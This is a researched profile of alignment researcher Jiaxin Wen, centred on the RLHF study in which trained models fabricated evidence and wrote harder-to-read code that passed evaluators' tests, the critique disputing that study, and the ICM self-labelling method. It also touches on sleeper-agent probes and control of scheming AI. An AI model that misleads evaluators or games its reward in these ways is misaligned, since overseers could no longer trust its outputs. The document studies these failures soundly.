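# Jiaxin Wen: career and research on supervising AI systems

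## Wen's training, collaborators and affiliations

Jiaxin Wen researches AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Wen studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Wen's research moved from dialogue systems to the supervision of language models. Since 2024, Wen has published with researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The most recent dated source for Wen's affiliation, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), lists the University of California, Berkeley.

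Most of Wen's recent research is about how developers can train and check AI systems on tasks that people can't reliably demonstrate or judge. Ordinary training methods depend on somebody knowing what a good answer looks like. When nobody does, a model can copy the mistakes in people's demonstrations or exploit the flaws in their feedback, and its developers may not notice.

### Basic terms

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The result is called a *pretrained* or *base* model. It has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper.

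As of 2024, the most popular way to turn such a model into an assistant was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Developers use these ratings to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how a person would rate a new output. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. They use a reward model because asking a person to rate every output during training would be far too expensive.

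This arrangement substitutes a proxy for what developers want. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person working under time pressure approves of it, and how the automatic scorer rates it. Training directly raises only the automatic score. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without doing better at the intended task. They cite a boat in a video game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly. Anyone watching can see the boat's failure, but a persuasive wrong answer about a long document is harder to spot, and an evaluator who approves it rewards the error.

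*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write that a model may fail to solve a hard problem reliably, and that a person may lack the time or expertise to notice the failure.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, rather than teaching it something new. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue that pretrained models already have rich representations of concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so later training should not need to teach them much about these. In a forum exchange, Wen objected that a commenter had conflated elicitation with scalable oversight, and added that elicitation methods could plausibly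 scale to tasks beyond human ability. The two problems are different because eliciting a correct answer from a model does not give a person an independent way to confirm it.

### Tsinghua, 2017–2024

Wen began a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology at Tsinghua in 2017, finished it in 2022 and stayed on for a master's. In a CV from early 2025, Wen names Minlie Huang, who heads Tsinghua's CoAI group, as adviser for both degrees. On an older homepage from around mid-2024, Wen also mentions working with Hongning Wang during the master's.

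Wen did several industry internships while studying for the degrees. Wen worked with the WeChat AI team at Tencent in 2020 and again in 2021, and with the foundation model team at Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of language models, in the second half of 2023. In March 2024, Wen began an internship with a language-model reasoning team at Ant Research. Wen's homepage lists the end date as June 2024, while the CV lists the employer as Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, and the end date as September.

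Much of the Tsinghua work concerned open-domain dialogue, meaning conversation on any subject. Wen was a joint first author of the EVA2.0 paper, a study of how to build Chinese dialogue models by large-scale pretraining, which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. The EVA model had 2.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A successor project, OPD, reached 6.3 billion, and Wen described it as the largest open-source Chinese model of its type. Both models are small by present standards and are now of historical interest. The group also released chatbots to the public. By Wen's count, Emohaa, designed for empathetic conversation, had received more than 520,000 calls, and the role-play system AI-Topia more than a million.

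The dialogue work seems to connect to Wen's later research more through its training data than through the models themselves, which Wen's homepage lists apart from the alignment work, as an additional interest in building large models. Most conversations in the training collections of the time had fewer than three turns. Re3Dial, a 2023 paper by Wen and co-authors, describes a method for automatically chaining short conversations into long ones, which produced a billion Chinese dialogue sessions averaging 11.3 turns. Under a homepage heading on synthetic data that evidently covers this paper, Wen asks whether developers can create good data for supervising models with no human involvement, and Wen later asked much the same question about labels.

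AutoCAD, a 2022 paper unrelated to the drafting software, is closer to Wen's later research. It addresses shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right label in its training data instead of on the text's meaning. For instance, a program that sorts film reviews might learn that reviews naming a certain director are favorable. One remedy is to add lightly edited copies of the training texts, changing only what is needed to reverse the correct label. The director's name then appears with both labels and no longer helps the program tell them apart. Earlier methods relied heavily on people to write such edits, or on designs specific to one task. Wen and co-authors automated the process by using a classifier to find the words that carry the label and a text generator to rewrite them. Models trained on the results did better on unfamiliar data,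 with performance comparable to or better than that of methods involving people.

Wen connected AutoCAD to oversight afterwards. On the homepage, Wen lists it under the robustness of reward models, reasoning that a reward model may rely on spurious features and so degrade any model trained against it. The AutoCAD experiments used ordinary language-understanding tasks, but the reasoning holds up because a reward model is also a kind of classifier, and a second model can learn to exploit its shortcuts.

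Earlier studies had mostly looked for abusive language that toxicity classifiers, programs that flag harmful text, catch easily. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023), Wen, Pei Ke and colleagues found that language models can also express toxicity indirectly, in ways that even state-of-the-art classifiers miss. Simple prompting was enough to produce such outputs, and reinforcement learning with a reward for implicit toxicity made them evade the classifiers more often. Training the classifiers on examples from the attack improved detection.

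This 2023 paper is the Tsinghua work closest to the following year's RLHF study, because in both a model trained by reinforcement learning produces output that its evaluator misjudges. In the 2023 paper, the researchers caused this deliberately by designing the reward to favor toxic text that classifiers would miss. In the RLHF study, Wen and colleagues followed common training practice, used human evaluators instead of classifiers, and looked for misleading behavior that nobody had asked for.

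### From Tsinghua to Berkeley

By spring 2024 Wen was working directly on oversight. In April Wen began an internship with the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU). The task decomposition paper, on splitting AI-written programs into parts so that people can repair them, appeared in June. According to Wen's homepage at the time, Wen was looking for a PhD place or a research post in "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people.

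Wen also joined MATS in June 2024, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. MATS lists Akbir Khan, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris as Wen's mentors and describes two topics, unintended deception that emerges from RLHF and the control of AI systems that may be scheming against their overseers. The summer cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, and its ten-week research phase took place in Berkeley. Wen became a research contractor at Anthropic in August, according to the CV.

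The RLHF paper followed in September 2024 and reports that this kind of training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. MATS credits Wen as its fellow on the project, although the paper still lists Wen's affiliation as Tsinghua. The NYU internship probably contributed too, as the last two authors, He He and Shi Feng, both had NYU affiliations at the time. Several of the same people also worked on two other papers from 2024, one on deploying AI models that their operators do not trust and one on AI agents with hidden backdoors.

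Two papers from June 2025 list Wen at different institutions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which introduced a way to train a model on labels it generates itself, lists Wen at Anthropic. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) lists UC Berkeley and a Berkeley email address. Both may be accurate, since researchers often publish work from one place after they have started at another. An author line is also weak evidence about a job, because it does not distinguish an employee from a contractor or a visitor.

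Wen contributed to research supported by the Anthropic Fellows Program, but the papers discussed here do not establish that Wen was a fellow. Anthropic launched the program as a pilot, offering 10 to 15 people funding and mentorship to work full-time on AI safety research for six months. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), describes AI agents that carry out alignment experiments. It states that part of the research was done through the program but does not specify which of the five authors were fellows. The August 2026 paper, also about automated research and announced by Anthropic on August 28, lists the program as an affiliation for its first author, Chen Yueh-Han, and lists only UC Berkeley for Wen.

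MATS lists Wen's position at Berkeley as "PhD candidate" in the heading of Wen's profile, but the older biography underneath still describes Wen as a master's student at Tsinghua.

### Main collaborators

Wen's co-authors on the oversight papers came mainly from UC Berkeley, NYU and Anthropic. The table shows seven of them, with their affiliations as listed on each paper.

| Paper | Date | Wen's affiliation | Collaborators and their institutions |
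|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Task Decomposition* | June 2024 | Tsinghua | Ruiqi Zhong (UC Berkeley) |
| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans* | September 2024 | Tsinghua | Ruiqi Zhong and Jacob Steinhardt (UC Berkeley); Ethan Perez (Anthropic); Samuel Bowman (Anthropic and NYU); He He (NYU); Shi Feng (NYU and George Washington University) |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation* | June 2025 | Anthropic | Ethan Perez and Jan Leike (Anthropic); He He (NYU); Shi Feng (George Washington University) |
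| *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* | June 2025 | UC Berkeley | He He (NYU); Shi Feng (George Washington University) |
| *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* | April 2026 | None given | Jan Leike (none given) |

Several scientists share Wen's name, so publication databases are an unreliable guide to the rest of Wen's work. As of May 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp had one entry that combined Wen's papers with papers on network coding, quantum optics and terrain mapping that do not appear in Wen's CV.

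Of the seven, He He and Shi Feng have written the most papers with Wen, at three each. They and Perez worked with Wen on the RLHF study, which documented how human approval can go wrong, and then on *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which tried to use no human labels. Wen's connection to Berkeley began before the affiliation, since Zhong was already a co-author in June 2024, when Wen was still at Tsinghua.

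## Experiments with human evaluators and the dispute over them

In 2024 Wen led two studies in which people checked AI-written work. One tested a way to make the checking easier, and the other tested whether RLHF makes it harder. Other researchers have since disputed how much the second study shows about ordinary training.

### Splitting programs so that people can repair them

Wen and colleagues presented the task decomposition study at ACL 2024, a conference on computational linguistics. They started from faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming-contest problems. Long programs are hard to debug, so a language model rewrote each one as several shorter functions, with a description of each function's purpose. The rewriting was meant to preserve the faults, so the researchers ran both versions on test cases and rejected a rewrite if its outputs differed from the original's.

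Some ways of splitting a program help more than others. To compare them, the researchers defined a measure called *assistive value*:

*η* = ∫₀ᵀ *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *q*(*t*) is the share of test cases that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time *t*, and *T* is the total time. A decomposition gets a high value if people who start from it reach a working program quickly.

Programmers then repaired different decompositions and wrote down what had helped or hindered them. Five pairs of better and worse decompositions from these repairs served as examples in GPT-4's prompts. GPT-4 then predicted what a person would criticize in a first attempt, revised the attempt and chose the most promising revision. Using actual repairs turned out to matter, because people who compared two decompositions without repairing them picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than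 chance. GPT-4 with the examples picked it 78.1% of the time.

For the main test, Wen and colleagues recruited 30 Python programmers, who worked for 177 hours in total. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medalists, and the other 19 could solve medium-level contest problems but rarely hard ones. On 30 problems that GPT-4 had failed, the non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the programs without help and 63.3% with the learned decompositions. The experts went from 56.7% to 90%. The non-experts' gain, described in the abstract as "33.3% more problems", was 33.3 percentage points, which means they solved more than twice as many problems. With the decompositions, they also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to pass an average of 68% of test cases. The decompositions helped very little on easy problems.

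Every program in this test was faulty, and the programmers' job was to repair it. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether decomposition helps people notice errors. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that they had not tested subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Their next study was about such errors.

### Correctness, approval and the training score

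In the RLHF study, published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, Wen and colleagues use *R*\* for true correctness, *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ for the rating of a person with limited time, and *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ for the automatic training score. Careful experts with unlimited time can usually establish *R*\*, but this is too expensive for training.

Training on *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ can also raise *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ. Suppose that hurried evaluators tend to believe answers containing statistics. A reward model trained on their ratings will probably favor statistics too, and a language model trained against it can then score higher by inventing them. People who read the new answers believe them for the same reason, so *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ and *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ both rise while *R*\* does not change.

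Tricks learned from the reward model's automatic score would work on people only if people had the same weakness as the reward model. If the language model exploited a flaw peculiar to the reward model, for instance by writing garbled text that scored well, people would reject the output. The language model also never trains against the human evaluators. So it was an open question whether the tricks would work on them.

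Wen and colleagues call the effect *U-Sophistry*, short for "unintended sophistry", because the developers do not intend it. The term does not imply that the model means to deceive anyone. They contrast it with *I-Sophistry*, or intended sophistry, which earlier researchers had produced by telling a model to deceive, training it on malicious examples or giving it a reward designed to be exploited. Most of the later dispute is about Wen and colleagues' claim that U-Sophistry emerged from "standard, innocuous practices".

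### The RLHF experiment

The researchers chose two tasks with known correct answers. The first, QuALITY, is a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). The researchers kept two of the four answer options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second, APPS, is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

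The researchers used Llama-2-7B for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for APPS, each with about seven billion parameters. They first trained both models to imitate good examples, then applied RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the model changes at each step. They compared the models just before and just after RLHF.

The researchers used three training rewards, two for QuALITY and one for programming. One QuALITY reward model was trained on human judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that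 passed the two easiest APPS tests. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between human verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, evaluated the QuALITY answers. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students evaluated the programs. The researchers had recruited 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for programming, but removed 10 from each group during training for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness and cheating. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The study covered 250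 questions per task and took 150 hours of human work.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

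Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both models got wrong, so an easier or harder mix of questions can't explain the rise. Wen and colleagues' published abstract gives the increases as 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These are also percentage points, and the QuALITY figure is for the task-specific reward model. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs on each task.

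With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, more often than if they had guessed at random. Wen's later method for hard-to-judge tasks, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses no human labels.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. A few gullible evaluators could not explain the results, because error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), as might be expected with ten evaluators. The evaluators did not try less hard on programs from the RLHF model. They spent slightly more time on them, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

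In another experiment, the researchers used true correctness as the training reward and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and wrong outputs misled people far less often than after training on the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the effect depended on the flaws in the reward, not just on reinforcement learning.

The evaluators' written explanations suggest what had changed. Both QuALITY models invented evidence, but before RLHF it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the fabrications more believable. One evaluator cited made-up statistics as a reason to agree.

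The programs became harder to read, the opposite of what the decomposition study had tried to achieve. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic fell back on writing a few tests, which the programs were good at passing. One RLHF program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full APPS tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full tests, and its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearly laid out.

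Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to catch a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in its prompt. The probe scored 99.3% on a measure for which 50% is chance. A similar probe did little better than chance on the RLHF model. Wen and colleagues conclude that success at detecting deliberately trained deception is a poor guide to success at detecting unintended deception. The probe may also have failed simply because a small model has no internal signal that its program is wrong, which would leave nothing to detect.

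### The failed replication

In December 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which later appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They had set out to build on the study's code and noticed odd behavior while reproducing its results. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they think the experiment's setup contained major bugs and so provides little evidence about whether this happens under standard training.

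Two of the problems affect QuALITY. First, the training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and found that in about 86 to 88% of examples they did not. A model that answered all the remaining questions correctly and guessed the others would score only about 56 or 57%. RLHF's failure to improve correctness on this task was therefore close to inevitable.

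Second, the reward model received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper mentions neither limitation. An appendix table does omit the story from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, although that model received part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out the true setup from the table.

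The critics' reproduced models each gave a single letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The released pre-RLHF model already answered B 88.5% of the time. The original authors had not known about this bias. It suggests training may have taught the model to defend a more or less arbitrary choice, which would fit the fabricated evidence that evaluators saw.

In the original study, the QuALITY model's correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, which fits poorly with this account. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have had something to learn from, though it could have picked up regularities in the questions and answer options without understanding the stories.

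Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, they got the original pattern: the training score went up while accuracy fell somewhat. For the corrected run, they gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a model that accepts much longer inputs. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt, which now told it to distrust quotations that did not match the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. (Their appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70% over the course of training.)

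That large improvement is strong evidence that the missing text had prevented the model from learning the task. The critics also write that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the two problems with the story, but their follow-up run does not support this. They shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts. Accuracy fell back to near chance, as they expected, yet the reward hacking did not return, so the change of model or prompts must have been enough to remove it. They did not test these two changes separately, partly because each full-story run took eight high-end processors about three days. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, which is fair, but this differs from their conclusion about the missing text.

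The critics' follow-up also depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking, which requires the training score to rise and accuracy to fall. Wen's definition of U-Sophistry only requires people to approve more outputs without a matching gain in correctness. A model whose arguments become more persuasive while its accuracy stays near chance would meet Wen's definition but not the critics'.

Nobody showed the retrained model's answers to human evaluators. At 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of its answers were still wrong. The false positive rate depends only on those wrong answers, which may have become more or less convincing than before.

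The critique casts less doubt on the programming experiment. The critics found that the experiment's code had cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit might encourage dense code, which would help explain why the programs became less readable. But the critics did not retrain a model on this task, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. A separate reason for caution is that the training reward was a rule about two easy tests. It correlated with human judgment but was not learned from human feedback, so this was an unusual kind of RLHF.

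### The authors' reply

Wen and co-authors replied to the critique and stood by their main claim. On truncation, they said that popular reinforcement learning software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories have it. This does not quite address the critics' complaint, which was less that the code shortened the stories than that it left most of the questions unanswerable. A developer who noticed this would presumably try to fix it.

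They also defended the reward model's lack of access to the story. They said that real evaluators with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, and that earlier oversight experiments had also given judges less information than the model. The point about time has some merit, since a QuALITY passage takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed and the study's evaluators had three minutes. But those evaluators could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. In one of the cited experiments, the judges had a tool that verified quotations. The task-specific reward model is also an odd substitute for hurried evaluators because, according to the original paper, the human judgments behind it came from people working without a time limit.

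The authors argued that the result was unintentional because they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They said that using a reward the model can exploit does not make the result intentional, since most practical rewards have flaws. They described intentionality as a spectrum and acknowledged that people might draw the line in different places.

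They are right that nobody asked the model to mislead anyone. But the reply also calls the study a "model organism", meaning a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study it. This is a more modest description than the original paper's "standard RLHF pipeline". The paper had distinguished its work from experiments with specially arranged rewards, but the QuALITY half of the study is closer to those experiments because its reward model had no access to the text it was judging.

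The bugs do not change the finding that evaluators, who had the whole passage and did not know which model they were judging, accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF. But the bugs do make it less clear how the model became so persuasive and how often developers should expect the same from a well-built training run. Finding out would require training a model with the full stories, as Chandna and colleagues did, and then giving people three minutes to judge its wrong answers.

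## Training a model on its own labels

Training a model on human approval can reward wrong answers, as it did in the RLHF study, so Wen next tried to do without that approval. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, published in June 2025 and revised in January 2026, Wen and colleagues have a pretrained model label examples, for instance by marking solutions to math problems true or false. They then train the model on those labels. An algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) chooses the labels.

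Training a model on its own labels is meant to draw out concepts it already has, such as truth and helpfulness, rather than teach it new ones. The premise is that the model has these concepts but often fails to apply them when prompted. The developer then has to pick out the right concept from everything else the model has learned.

An earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looked for a pattern in a network's internal activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but so do other features, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement. Wen and colleagues also required that the labels help predict one another.

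### The score

ICM gives a set *D* of labeled examples the score

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P*(*D*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labeled examples)

Here *x*ᵢ is an example and *y*ᵢ is its label. To calculate *P*, or *mutual predictability*, the algorithm hides one label, puts all the other labeled examples in the model's prompt and records the probability that the model assigns to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. If the labels follow a rule that the model recognizes, such as "true when the math is right", each label is easy to predict from the rest and *P* is high.

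*P* alone would reward giving every item the same label, because a model that has just read a hundred examples labeled True will probably predict True for the next one whatever it contains. *I* counts logical conflicts to prevent this. For example, two solutions to one math problem can't both be true if their final answers differ. When the task is to compare two responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. These rules are crude, and the math rule would still allow a model to mark every solution false. The constant *α* sets the weight of *P* against *I*.

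In this example, a problem has two proposed solutions, A and B, that reach different answers. The probabilities below are invented, and the other labels are assumed to contribute equally under both labelings.

| | A True, B True | A True, B False |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A's label, given the rest | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Probability of B's label, given the rest | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| *P* (sum of the logarithms) | −1.14 | −0.46 |
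| *I* (A against B, and B against A) | 2 | 0 |
| *U*, with *α* = 50 | −59.0 | −23.1 |

The second labeling scores about 36 points higher, and only 2 of those points come from the conflict. Wen and colleagues start with *α* at 50, so a fairly small difference in *P* can outweigh a contradiction. They found that maximizing *U* still left many contradictions among the labels, so they added a separate step to repair them.

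### The search

A thousand examples with two possible labels each have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, far too many to check, so ICM uses a search based on *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a worse labeling early on to avoid getting stuck.

The search begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. In preliminary experiments, labeling the whole dataset at the start, either randomly or with first guesses, often trapped the search in a poor solution, and starting with no labels gave the model too little context.

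At each step, the algorithm picks another example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labeled examples. It is much more likely to pick unlabeled examples that share a consistency rule with labeled ones, but it can also return to an example and correct its label. If the new label conflicts with an old one, the algorithm tries every consistent way of labeling the pair and adopts the best one if it raises *U*. It does this before deciding whether to keep the new label, because otherwise it might reject a correct label only because it contradicted earlier, wrong ones.

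The algorithm keeps any change that raises *U*. If a change lowers *U* by Δ, the algorithm keeps it with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and gradually falls. With the published settings, the algorithm has an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers *U* by 2 at the first step and about a 17% chance after 2,560 steps. It must accept some decreases throughout because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a new label can raise *U* only by making other labels easier to predict or by leading to the repair of a conflict.

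The random initial labels do not seem to matter much. In a test on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues made all of them wrong.

### Results on tasks with known answers

The researchers tested ICM on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions. GSM8K-verification contains right and wrong solutions to grade-school math problems. Alpaca contains pairs of responses to a user's request, and the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless one. The researchers used versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K-verification and 70 billion for the other two.

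| Benchmark | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K-verification | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels for TruthfulQA and math were gold labels (the answers treated as correct). For Alpaca, one person judged each pair, while the test answers were the majority view of four people. ICM therefore beat rather noisy human labels on Alpaca and came within about a point of gold labels on the other two benchmarks. Without any examples in the prompt, the untrained models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, 48% on math and 50% on Alpaca.

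Wen and colleagues write that the results at first seemed "too good to be true". They reran the experiments from a file with the labels removed, and one co-author reproduced the findings on another model with separate code. They also considered whether Llama had seen the benchmarks during pretraining. One of their arguments against this is that the model did poorly when prompted without examples. That is weak evidence, since ICM is meant to bring out knowledge that such prompts miss.

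To test ICM on a task where models outperform people, Wen and colleagues used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. They chose the task to study a hidden ability and did not aim to make models better at it. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on 100 pairs, while ICM reached about 80%, the same as with gold labels. The human labels collected for training were only 53.8% accurate.

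The researchers also designed a task that ICM could not do. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Preferring poems that mention the sun is a simple rule, but it is unrelated to a pretrained model's concept of a good poem, so Wen and colleagues say it is not *salient* to the model. Searching for coherent labels cannot reveal a developer's preferences when they are not salient in this sense.

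Wen and colleagues therefore don't propose removing people altogether. People still have to describe the task or write the principles an assistant should follow, and check that the model interprets them as intended. Wen and colleagues suggest scalable oversight techniques for that check, so the method leaves part of the original problem unsolved.

### From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude 4 Sonnet

The two versions of the paper differ most in how they describe training a general assistant. In the first version, ICM labeled 6,000 of the nearly 400,000 comparisons in a dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the remaining comparisons, and trained a final reward model on the result. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human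 labels.

They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised one. The reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, and Wen's RLHF study had shown that this kind of automatic score can diverge from correctness. Both assistants were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on much more data and won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

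The revised version uses the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, and its result is more modest. The assistant trained without human labels matches the human-supervised one on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

The reward-model results in the revision help explain the change. ICM had a clear advantage when human labels were scarce. A Claude 3.5 Haiku reward model trained on 5,000 unlabeled comparisons beat one trained on 512 human-labeled ones by 15.2%, and for Claude 4 Sonnet the margin was 6%. With 5,000 human labels available, ICM was still slightly ahead on Haiku but behind on Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two difficult test sets, on which most reward models scored close to chance but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%.

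Wen and colleagues find this unsurprising because ICM can't go beyond what a model already knows. They expect ICM to overtake human labels once models are broadly superhuman. That may be right, but in this comparison the more capable model benefited more from human labels. With only two models, this is weak evidence of a trend.

The revision also describes a version of ICM for larger jobs. The original version has to fit all the labeled examples into one prompt, which rules out long inputs, and it adds labels one at a time. The new version divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part and has it relabel the part left out. If labels conflict, the one the model is most confident in determines the others.

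### How much simpler methods achieve

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested ICM's components separately to find out which mattered. They measured how much each component closed the performance gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many gold-labeled examples.

A few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example did about as well as several correctly labeled ones. Random labels don't show which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by making the task and its format clearer to the model.

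The researchers then tried *bootstrapping*, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples in the next. Combined with a rule that made the predictions logically consistent, this closed 83 to 100% of the gap. Training the model on the resulting labels, instead of just prompting with them, closed 91 to 99%. On the author-gender task, the untrained model was already about 75% accurate in their tests, compared with roughly 65% in Wen and colleagues' paper, which left much less for any method to elicit.

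Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching a few thousand gold labels on these benchmarks "is not a very high bar". When they increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, performance with gold labels improved by around 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly either failed to improve or collapsed to near chance. The models probably learned something new from the larger sets of gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

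They also had trouble reproducing ICM. They ran the published code with settings they had confirmed with its authors, and label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would not be a fair solution, because a developer without correct labels can't tell where the peak is. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

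Computing time was another obstacle. According to the first version of the ICM paper, labeling an example usually takes two or three passes through the model. The revision changes "passes" to "iterations", and each iteration requires a pass for every example labeled so far. Labeling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

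In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's website, Wen, Ankner and colleagues write that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA forbids two different answers to a question from both being correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually used requires answers with the same gold label to receive the same predicted label. This leaks some of the gold labels into a method that is supposed to use none. For example, if four wrong answers name four different cities and the model can tell that one is wrong, the rule marks the other three wrong too. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole TruthfulQA result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was only moderately worse without any consistency rule.

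### Whether coherence matters

Wen and colleagues think ICM works mainly because of mutual predictability. They report that removing the consistency rules often left its best performance unchanged but made collapse more likely, and almost certain on Alpaca. After they announced the paper on an alignment forum, a commenter there who mentored follow-up work was "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating the project, also thought that consistency and cue words in the prompts, such as "truthfulness", were much larger factors.

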